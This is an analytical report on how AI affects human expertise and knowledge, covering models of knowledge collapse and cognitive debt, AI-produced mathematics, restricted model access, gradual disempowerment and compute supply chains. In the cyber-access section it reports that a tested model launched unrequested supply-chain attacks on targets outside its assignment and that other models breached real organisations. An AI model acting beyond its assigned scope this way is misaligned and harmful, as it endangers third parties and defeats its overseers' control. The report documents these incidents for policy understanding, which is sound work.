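Three recent papers model parts of this process mathematically. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how a society could lose knowledge through people's ordinary decisions about how much to learn. They separate general knowledge, which is useful to everybody, from knowledge of one person's situation. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language summary from MIT, uses investing as an example. How shares and government bonds work is general knowledge, while an investor's tolerance for risk and other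 sources of income are specific to that investor. People usually learn both at once. Someone who reads about pensions to choose one also learns how pensions work, and other people benefit when that understanding spreads.

An AI that gives good personal advice removes the main reason for reading about pensions, and the general knowledge was a by-product of the reading. In the equations, *e* is a person's learning effort, *X* is the stock of general knowledge, *Y* is how precisely the person knows their own situation, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's personal advice:

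Y = starting knowledge + λ₁e + τ

Payoff = A·G(X) + B·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

1/X next period = 1/(X + λ₂·I·e) + Σ²

G converts precision into the chance that a guess is close enough to be useful. A and B are fixed weights, and the last term in the payoff is the deduction for effort. Because G(X) multiplies G(Y), personal advice is useless without some general knowledge, as when a doctor sees the symptoms but knows nothing about the disease. In the third equation, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. The λs are the rates at which effort becomes knowledge.

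More accurate advice raises Y directly, so people make less effort and general knowledge shrinks. That makes effort less rewarding, so people cut it again. Whether this process stops depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues find a dividing line at 4. When X is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², but the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2. A higher power of a very small number is smaller, so people make less effort than is needed to maintain X.

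Above the line, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and once the AI's advice passes a certain accuracy, every society does. Below the line, a society keeps some general knowledge, but more accurate advice still reduces it, and under a mild technical condition people end up worse off once accuracy passes some finite level. Pooling knowledge more widely helps in both cases.

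Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical, and no number in it comes from data. An elasticity of 4 means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third, which seems large. Estimates of the elasticity of working hours with respect to pay are usually below 1, although effort to learn may respond more, since reading about pensions is easier to skip than work. Students spent less time on word problems after ChatGPT appeared, which shows that effort responds to the reward, but the elasticity can't be calculated from this because nobody knows how much the reward fell.

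*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity and that the theory assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. The second objection is only partly fair, because Acemoglu and colleagues add a version in which AI generates new general knowledge, as it can in mathematics, where software can check a proof. In that version, general knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. If AI produced enough general knowledge, that reduction would hardly matter to anyone who still had access to the AI.

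In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the theory belong to identical cohorts whose lives never overlap, so there are no elders to pass on what they know. Adding elders would probably slow the loss, but elders retire too, and if the young have stopped learning, the delay may last only a generation. The theory also has no experts, only people who each learn a bit more or less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a theory by Ide (2025) that comes closer to the ministry's problem. In it, firms automate entry-level tasks and so interrupt the passing of *tacit knowledge* (know-how that people have not written down) from experts to novices.

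There is some evidence that people contribute less to public knowledge. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. They found that activity fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Because of that comparison, a general decline in such sites is unlikely to explain the drop. Programmers already had little incentive to contribute, since someone who fixes a rare bug benefits mostly from having a working system and little from writing up the fix for strangers. Acemoglu and colleagues also report that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

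But fewer public answers need not mean less knowledge. Many questions on such sites have been asked before, and a programmer who gets the answer from a model spares someone else from repeating it. The loss comes when a model helps someone solve a new problem, because the solution stays in a private conversation, where the provider may be able to learn from it but other programmers can't. It also matters whether specialist sites survive alongside the general models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another theoretical paper, shows that replacing several specialised sources with a single global one makes people learn less about at least one thing.

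### A debt that grows in quiet years

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, asks why people would let their ability to check AI run down when they will need it in a crisis. Each person has cognitive capital *k*, the ability to reason unaided, and cognitive debt *b*, a stock of work done with AI that the person could not reproduce, verify or correct. Each period the person hands a share *a* of the hard thinking to AI and does an amount *x* of deliberate practice:

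k next period = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

b next period = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx

Ability fades at rate δ, and people rebuild it by thinking for themselves, ℓ(1 − a), or by practising. Debt grows at rate r, and each use of AI adds to it, d(a). Only practice reduces it. In normal times, output is k multiplied by a factor that rises with AI use. When the AI fails or cannot solve a problem, that factor shrinks, and output also falls in proportion to the debt.

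Every period without a crisis makes people less worried about one. If they lower their estimate of the risk by a tenth each time, an estimate of 30% drops to about 10% after ten quiet periods. They therefore use more AI, their debt rises relative to their ability, and a crisis becomes more likely while they expect it less. Meng borrows the idea from the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that long calm periods encourage risky borrowing. After a failure, people under pressure to keep up their output may use more AI to fix the AI's mistakes.

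As with the consultancy, people deciding how much to use AI overlook the effects on everyone else. A society's capacity to catch AI errors depends on its members' combined unaided ability, so when one analyst lets hers fade, everyone else is slightly less protected. Meng adds that people also ignore how their AI use makes a general crisis more likely and raises the output that employers expect from everyone else.

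In Meng's simulation, ability fades by 4% a period, debt grows by 10%, and people start with a perceived crisis risk of 30%. None of these figures comes from data, and the growth of debt is especially doubtful. In the model, an analyst who gives up AI and goes back to writing every paper herself would still see her debt grow by 10% a period unless she did extra practice. In reality, she would presumably fill in many of the gaps as she worked. Meng also assumes that, at high levels of AI use, debt outgrows what people gain from doing their own work, and this assumption is a large part of the conclusion. Meng acknowledges that people who understood the whole system would not necessarily relax in quiet periods, and leaves open how large the effect is.

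In another of Meng's results, the most skilled people use AI the most because it multiplies what they can already do. They may end up less capable without AI than people who started with less skill. But the ranking reverses if AI helps weaker workers more, as it did in the trial where the students of the weakest tutors gained the most.

### A threshold near 0.85

The most alarming numbers come from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They claim that human capability falls gently as AI improves and then collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert level. Their main variables are human capability *H*, the share of tasks delegated to AI *D*, and the AI's capability *K*, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

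dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and learn faster if they already know something. They forget in proportion to what they delegate, at rate β. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are (at a speed set by γ) and when their colleagues delegate (at a speed set by δ). The small number ε lets someone with no skill begin to relearn.

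Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different values of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85 and 0.162 at K = 0.90. They placed the threshold at the value of K where capability fell most steeply, which ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 as they changed the other settings.

In the equations without random variation, the state in which people keep their skills remains stable until K reaches 1. The simulation's threshold is lower, at 0.85, because chance fluctuations push people into dependence earlier. The simulated people also start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate more when the AI is better than they are, so the threshold may partly reflect where they started.

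They then tested rules that make people do a fixed share of tasks without AI, with K at 0.90.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20% rule leaves people with 92% more capability than no rule, but having no rule leaves them with very little. Even with the 20% rule, people lose more than 60% of their starting capability of about 0.8. The paper's introduction describes a 20% rule as preserving the majority of human capability, which its own figures contradict.

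Only part of the theory rests on data. Park and colleagues worked out forgetting rates for four fields from one observation each: 0.047 per session for mathematics students in Turkey, 0.02 per week for Polish colonoscopy doctors, 0.01 per month for drivers who used satellite navigation and 0.002 per month for airline pilots. Each fit is bound to be perfect because it has one unknown and one observation, as Park and colleagues more or less admit. The Turkish students had learned less new material rather than forgotten old mathematics, so their rate does not measure forgetting. For the pilots, 38% failed certain tasks, and Park and colleagues treated this as if the average pilot had lost 38% of the skill.

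Park and colleagues also fitted the capability equation to 102 results from PISA, the international tests of fifteen-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but they accept that the scores don't show what caused the decline. The scores also aren't evidence about frontier models, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. They assumed values of 0.7 for the share of work that AI can take over and 0.5 for the strength of pressure from colleagues.

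Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four exams by expert scores, which gave 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By this measure, the world crossed the threshold more than three years ago. But exam scores are a poor guide to who can do a job, and Park and colleagues treat them as upper bounds. They also say the threshold is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

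### Are beginners already losing work?

All of this would matter less if employers kept hiring beginners. The best-known evidence that they may not be doing so is the "Canaries" series by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford, which tracks employment through payroll records. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers, so the gap is specific to young workers. If that gap lasted and reduced the number of new experts by the same proportion, the drop would almost match the fall from 50 newcomers to 40 in the worked example.

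That condition is far from certain. Young people who miss out on an exposed job may start in a related one and move into the exposed one at thirty. Payroll records also show only who has a job, not what they learn in it. An employer might hire a fifth fewer juniors and train the rest better, or hire as many as before and teach them nothing.

Remote work is a rival explanation for why beginners are losing ground in hiring. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so people can also do them from home. Beginners are harder to teach remotely, so an employer whose staff work from home might prefer experienced recruits even without AI. If remote work is the cause, beginners should be losing ground in all jobs that people can do from home, including those that AI does badly, and the decline should have begun with the pandemic in 2020. If AI is the cause, the gap between beginners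 and experienced workers should open after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and, among employers with similar rules on working from home, be widest where AI does beginners' tasks well. Both could contribute. Losing beginners reduces the later supply of experts in much the same way whatever the cause, but the remedy depends heavily on the cause, because restricting AI would not bring back beginners whom employers turned away for another reason.

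### Whether a lost skill can come back

A society that runs short of experts will still have their books, reports and recorded lectures. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied an extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who said that newcomers developed judgment over years of working beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nobody trained new designers, much of this judgment would disappear with the old ones, and later builders would have to reinvent part of it even if they had the records.

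History gives them some support. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and still needed about four years after the war to test one. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project, and took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding in 1947 to build one. The American laboratory at Los Alamos had taken a little over two years, without knowing whether a bomb would work. But the Soviets and British spent much of their time building reactors and producing plutonium, which they would have had to do however much they knew about design. So the comparison shows that documents didn't make the job quick, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing tacit knowledge.

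Policy analysis is probably easier to recover than bomb design. More of it is written down, and a beginner can practise on old cases whose outcomes are known. If models remain available, they can also help to teach it, since learners can do well with their explanations. It is harder to recover the skill of noticing when a model's plausible forecast is wrong, because a beginner can't safely learn that from the same model, and experienced analysts may never have written down how they do it.

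Park and colleagues are much more pessimistic about recovery, but their equation doesn't support their claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to relearn the skill. They say that going from no capability to 0.5 without any AI would take roughly 2,000 time units. It would take only 1,000 even if people kept learning at their very slow initial speed. In the equation, learning speeds up as capability returns, and solving it with the same values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92 units. In a separate test in the paper, recovery takes about 78 units.

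### Whether expertise moves instead

Perhaps experts become expert in something else instead of disappearing. An analyst who no longer cleans traffic counts may get better at deciding which questions to ask, or at explaining to a minister why the answer is uncertain. A profession that kept all its old skills would have little time to learn new ones.

Park and colleagues tried to test this reply with a version of their equations that has two skills. When AI took over one skill and people spent all the time they saved on the other, total capability ended slightly higher than before. When AI became good at both, people's ability in both collapsed. The collapse is limited evidence against the reply, because people in the model can never develop a third skill. But it shows that the reply depends on a supply of valuable work that AI does badly and that people can move into in time. That supply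 becomes less reliable as models take on a wider range of tasks.

Beginners may also need to do the old work before they can do the new. Today's senior analyst can judge a model's forecast partly because she once made hundreds of her own. Her successors lose nothing by skipping that stage if people can learn to judge forecasts without making them. But if the skill comes from making forecasts, it would disappear once the analysts who trained that way were gone.

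To settle this, researchers would need more than better employment figures. They would have to compare people who entered a profession before models took over the beginners' tasks with people who entered afterwards, at the same number of years into the job. They could give both groups model-written analyses with planted errors and count how many each group catches. They would also need to test the new tasks that are supposed to have replaced the old ones, because otherwise a group that had learned different skills would look as if it had lost skills. Pay and hiring times could give an earlier sign. If good judges of a model's work are becoming scarce, employers should be paying more for experienced staff relative to beginners and taking longer to fill senior posts, although that could also happen because AI had made experienced people more productive.

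## How research ability moves into the AI companies

A country could keep all its experts and still fall behind on hard problems if someone else owned the best tool for solving them. How far it fell behind would depend on who owns the tool, who may use it, who chooses the problems and who can check the results. These can be different people. For example, few astronomers own a large telescope, but committees of astronomers usually decide who may use one and where to point it, and other astronomers can examine the data afterwards.

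The change is clearest in mathematics. Mathematicians used to need little more than a library, colleagues and time, and anyone with the training could check a published proof. In 2026, AI companies began to announce solutions to famous open problems, some of them produced by models that nobody outside the company could use.

### What OpenAI released

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families, and a family may include several proofs or consequences of one result, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also lists a partial result towards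 the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, the model produced results worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. That figure is rough, because OpenAI decided what was worth publishing and some of the proofs may be wrong.

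About 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Human readers have to check the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of results, which have no Lean proof.

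The writing varies in quality as much as the mathematics does. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the day of the release began a new era for the subject.

### Knowing that a proof works and knowing why

A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand it. An OpenAI model settled a well-known question of Paul Erdős about distances between points with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version that followed ran to 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the 18-page proof could cite a deep earlier result, which the Lean version had to derive from scratch.

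Anthropic has since announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the Guardian, describes 17 million lines of Lean, about 250,000 pages, which hundreds or thousands of specialists are trying to understand. Reading them at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says that the AI proofs she has examined bury the ideas.

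This is an unusually pure case of Zittrain's intellectual debt, since mathematicians may know for certain that a statement is true without knowing why. But AI results don't always leave such a debt. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Mathematicians quickly understood the counterexample, which showed that people had approached the problem in the wrong way. There was great progress a month later on Hadamard matrices, a kind of grid of plus and minus ones, but no indication of how anyone had reached it.

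Outsiders also have to confirm that the Lean code and the readable paper contain the same argument. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

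Sometimes outsiders have no proof to check. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. That is a sensible precaution after the errors of early October, but it leaves the checking to the company's appointees.

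### Who may use the model, and who picks the problems

OpenAI says it is working to release the mathematics model responsibly but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Before publishing the manuscripts, it consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of nine prominent researchers. The group had asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. The group begins *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It fears a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

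Martin Hairer, a member of the group, says two American companies would control one of the main tools of research, and he doesn't see open-weight models as an alternative because they trail the best ones. Martin Bridson, who heads the Clay Mathematics Institute, compares access to AI models with access to the particle collider at CERN, which is decided by a research board advised by scientific committees. He asks why the companies should decide who can use their models. Both spoke around a meeting at the Royal Society in London, which Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) describes.

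OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a fund that gives some researchers access to their models. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London points out that no institution in Romania, where she was born, can apply. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published by OpenAI, the company also offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, but ChatGPT does not include the unreleased model.

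Whoever controls the model also controls which questions get answered. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, an opinion piece, recounts that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after rumours that Anthropic had solved it, and spent about $15–20 million on computing. A mathematician trying to beat a rival can't usually spend that much. A subtler risk is that research drifts towards questions that suit AI. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports that mathematicians warned of this in a declaration drafted after a conference in Leiden.

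Mathematicians disagree about how much of this matters. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), admits that he fears for his job but argues that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether people or machines make the discoveries. On that view, 719 freely available manuscripts are welcome, even if many need correction. Bridson and Hairer's objection is mainly about the future, since a company that publishes its results freely now could later charge for them.

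Research ability is also spreading outside the AI companies, though the most capable model has not been released. Many mathematicians already do research with models that anyone can buy. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta says that mathematicians used its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window to help solve five open problems.

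### What it costs to solve one problem

In a lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI companies announce their successes but say much less about their failures, and that they often do not disclose their costs or how much human experts helped. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, takes this lecture as its starting point.

Adamczewski and Bloom's test avoids these problems because outsiders set the questions in advance. Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of more than 1,200 problems that Erdős posed, picked 68 unsolved ones that he considered important and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, solved two. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved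 none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, most with larger budgets and some with a different setup. Astra solved five of the 68 at least once.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

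All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful ones cost less than $5,500 in total, so over 97% of the money went to failed attempts. A university department could easily afford any of these solutions if it knew which problem to try. Because it can't know this in advance, the advantage goes to organizations that can pay for hundreds of failed attempts.

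Requiring a Lean proof probably makes Astra look weaker than it is, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. The 3% score can't be compared with the roughly 9% in OpenAI's own release, because OpenAI tested a different model on problems it had selected. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after Epoch announced the test, so outsiders did not have to wait long to use the model that solved these five problems.

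### Whose discovery it was

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. Claude may have used evidence that only the group had to draw a conclusion that the group had missed. To divide the credit fairly, a judge would need to know what the group had concluded before it consulted Claude, and how soon it would have reached the same conclusion without Claude. The judge could answer the first question from dated notes and a record of the conversation, but could not answer the second with certainty.

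The dispute also shows that biology research has moved into AI companies less than mathematics research has. A model can attempt an Erdős problem with a library and a computer, but somebody has to do laboratory work to establish what an enzyme does. For now, much of that work happens in universities. If the company that supplies the model gets the public credit, however, funders may underestimate how much the university's four years of work mattered.

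The Navier–Stokes proof led to a sharper dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, an academic mathematician, had been working on the problem together, and they allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute by comparing the published work, because two people, or a person and a model, can reach the same idea independently.

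### The strongest functions go to selected users

Some providers now sell a model to the public but restrict its most dangerous functions to selected users. In September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers may use the full abilities. Anthropic also limits the strongest cyber functions of Claude Mythos 5 to selected users.

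The safety reason is strong. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help a thief as well as the hospital. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulated networks with its cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they trust) on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Even Bridson, who objects to private ownership of fundamental knowledge, accepts secrecy for something like a method of breaking the encryption that protects online trade.

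But the restriction creates problems for everyone else. Suppose the transport ministry's security team is not on the list. It has to defend the traffic-control system with weaker tools than some other defenders have, and weaker than an attacker would have if a comparable model leaked. It also has to take the provider's word for how dangerous the model is, because it can't test the full version. The ministry still benefits if the selected users find and fix holes in widely used software, but only if it installs the fixes promptly, because a published fix can show attackers where the hole was.

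Restricting a general-purpose model can also keep out harmless users. If a company withholds a model because it is good at writing cyberattacks, mathematicians can't use it to prove theorems either. The public version of Astra, which does mathematics but refuses advanced cyber work, shows that a provider can separate the two uses to some extent.

### What the companies report about their own research

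The companies' AI research is even harder to inspect from outside, and most of the figures come from the companies. Anthropic says that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

The model's share can also rise without the model taking over any work that people used to do. A laboratory might have 100 projects, 99 led by people and one by a model. If the model then starts 34 small studies that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, it leads 35 of 134 projects, or 26%, while the people do exactly what they did before. An outsider would need to know how the number and importance of projects had changed to tell whether this explains Anthropic's figure.

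OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still direct the system and set research priorities. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to step in. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, which would presumably need less help, by March 2028.

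In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) independently tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not simply have learned the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

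The result rests on only two cases, and authors may judge a rival treatment of their own question harshly. Newer models have appeared since July. Still, the result fits the companies' caveats fairly well, since the agents could carry out research but not produce work that experts in the question would accept. It fits less well with the second round of First Proof, a project that gave AI systems ten mathematical problems with no published solutions. Expert referees, who did not know which system had written which answer, passed at least one answer to seven of the problems. The difference may be that a mathematical problem specifies what counts as a solution, while an AI researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running and whether the result means anything.

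If the companies' figures reflect a real shift, their lead could grow, because each unreleased model would help to build the next. The lead could stay much as it is if the figures mostly reflect extra work of little value. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is true until someone independent can examine the work.

### Whether people lose influence with their work

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that people will lose political power when a society no longer needs their work. They argue that governments, markets and culture serve people tolerably well partly because these institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can exert pressure by withholding their labour or money. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, the institutions lose a reason to look after them.

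If the eight officials in the transport ministry threaten to resign over a forecast they think is misleading, the minister has a problem, because she can't write policy without them. Once a model can do their work, she can let them go. This can happen even if the model works properly and nobody intends it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same across a whole society, through many decisions that each make sense. They compare the outcome to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need little from their citizens and often give them little say. They also expect people's loss of economic power to spread, because a company that gains such power can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the loss harder to reverse.

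The argument is theoretical and depends on institutions serving ordinary people fairly well today, which may not be the case. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. If that is right, ordinary people have less influence to lose than the argument implies, but they would also find it harder to stop further losses. The finding is less stark than it sounds, though, because average and rich Americans want the same thing on most questions.

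Influence also probably depends less on being needed than the argument implies. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the argument can reply that many countries extended the vote when they needed mass armies and a large industrial workforce, and that rights which arose from need may not outlast it. This is hard to settle from history, because there has not yet been a society in which most people's work was unnecessary. The argument also holds only if AI replaces people almost completely, and the Copenhagen laboratory and the two rejected papers suggest that it has not done so even in research.

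Mathematicians' dealings with OpenAI are a small early test of how much influence people keep. According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board, and agreed when they preferred to form an independent group. OpenAI then followed some of the group's advice, publishing the number of problems it had tried and estimates of the computing it had used. It did not publish the prompts, which the group had also requested. OpenAI plans to go on testing its most advanced models on mathematics, and the group has no power to stop it.

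The Association for Human Mathematics, which reportedly has 752 members, has called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, instead recommends lasting partnerships with industry, on condition that mathematicians guide them. A boycott would hurt OpenAI as long as the company needs mathematicians to explain what its results mean and why they matter. It would do much less harm if a later model could write proofs that people found easy to follow.

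## How access to the models can be lost

A user can lose access to a model suddenly, sometimes because of a company the user has never heard of. Suppose an official in the transport ministry asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to check a traffic forecast. She uses an account that her employer pays for and an application that another company may have built on Claude. The model runs in a data centre that Anthropic rents, often through a large cloud company, and which needs advanced chips. If any of these becomes unavailable, she gets no answer.

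| Link | Who or what can interrupt it | How soon users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers, governments that restrict exports, a war or earthquake near the factories | Months, because installed chips keep working |
| Data centre | Its owner, a power cut, a technical fault | Minutes |
| Cloud company | The company itself, through a fault or a contract dispute | Minutes for a fault, longer for a dispute |
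| Model | The provider, or a government that gives it orders | Minutes to hours |
| Application | Its maker, or a provider that stops supplying it | Minutes to months |
| Account | The provider, the employer, a law about who may use the model | At once |

### The suppliers behind the provider

Anthropic described its place in this chain in its 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Companies must list their risks in such a filing, and their lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, so listing a risk is weak evidence that it is likely. The contracts and sales figures in the filing are more informative.

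Most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at one company, TSMC. The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business* reports Anthropic's warning that a blockade, military conflict or natural disaster there could severely disrupt supply, and that factories elsewhere are at too early a stage to help much. Even without a disaster, TSMC has at times failed to meet demand and left Anthropic short of chips. In a blockade, Claude would keep running on the chips already in data centres, and users would feel the shortage gradually, through tighter limits and higher prices.

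Three of Anthropic's main suppliers, Google, Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, compete with it by developing their own AI models. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has also committed $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. Google and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic and sell Claude to their cloud customers. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

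These ties give users some protection. Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic and keep about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude they sell, so they would lose money by cutting it off. Anthropic also has several suppliers, so a dispute with one would not necessarily stop the service. A sudden fault is harder to work around. Anthropic says in the filing that if a major data centre failed, the others might not easily take over its work, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *Anthropic上市文件近百頁談風險 從台積電供應到AI威脅人類生存*.

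Every data centre also comes under some country's laws. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. A ministry in France or Brazil that wants a frontier model will therefore nearly always rely on a company that must obey the US or Chinese government. Neither country is self-sufficient, though. American AI companies, for example, need Taiwanese chips.

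An open-weight model removes some dependencies, but its user still needs chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A ministry storing it at one byte per parameter would need about twenty AI chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, just to hold the model.

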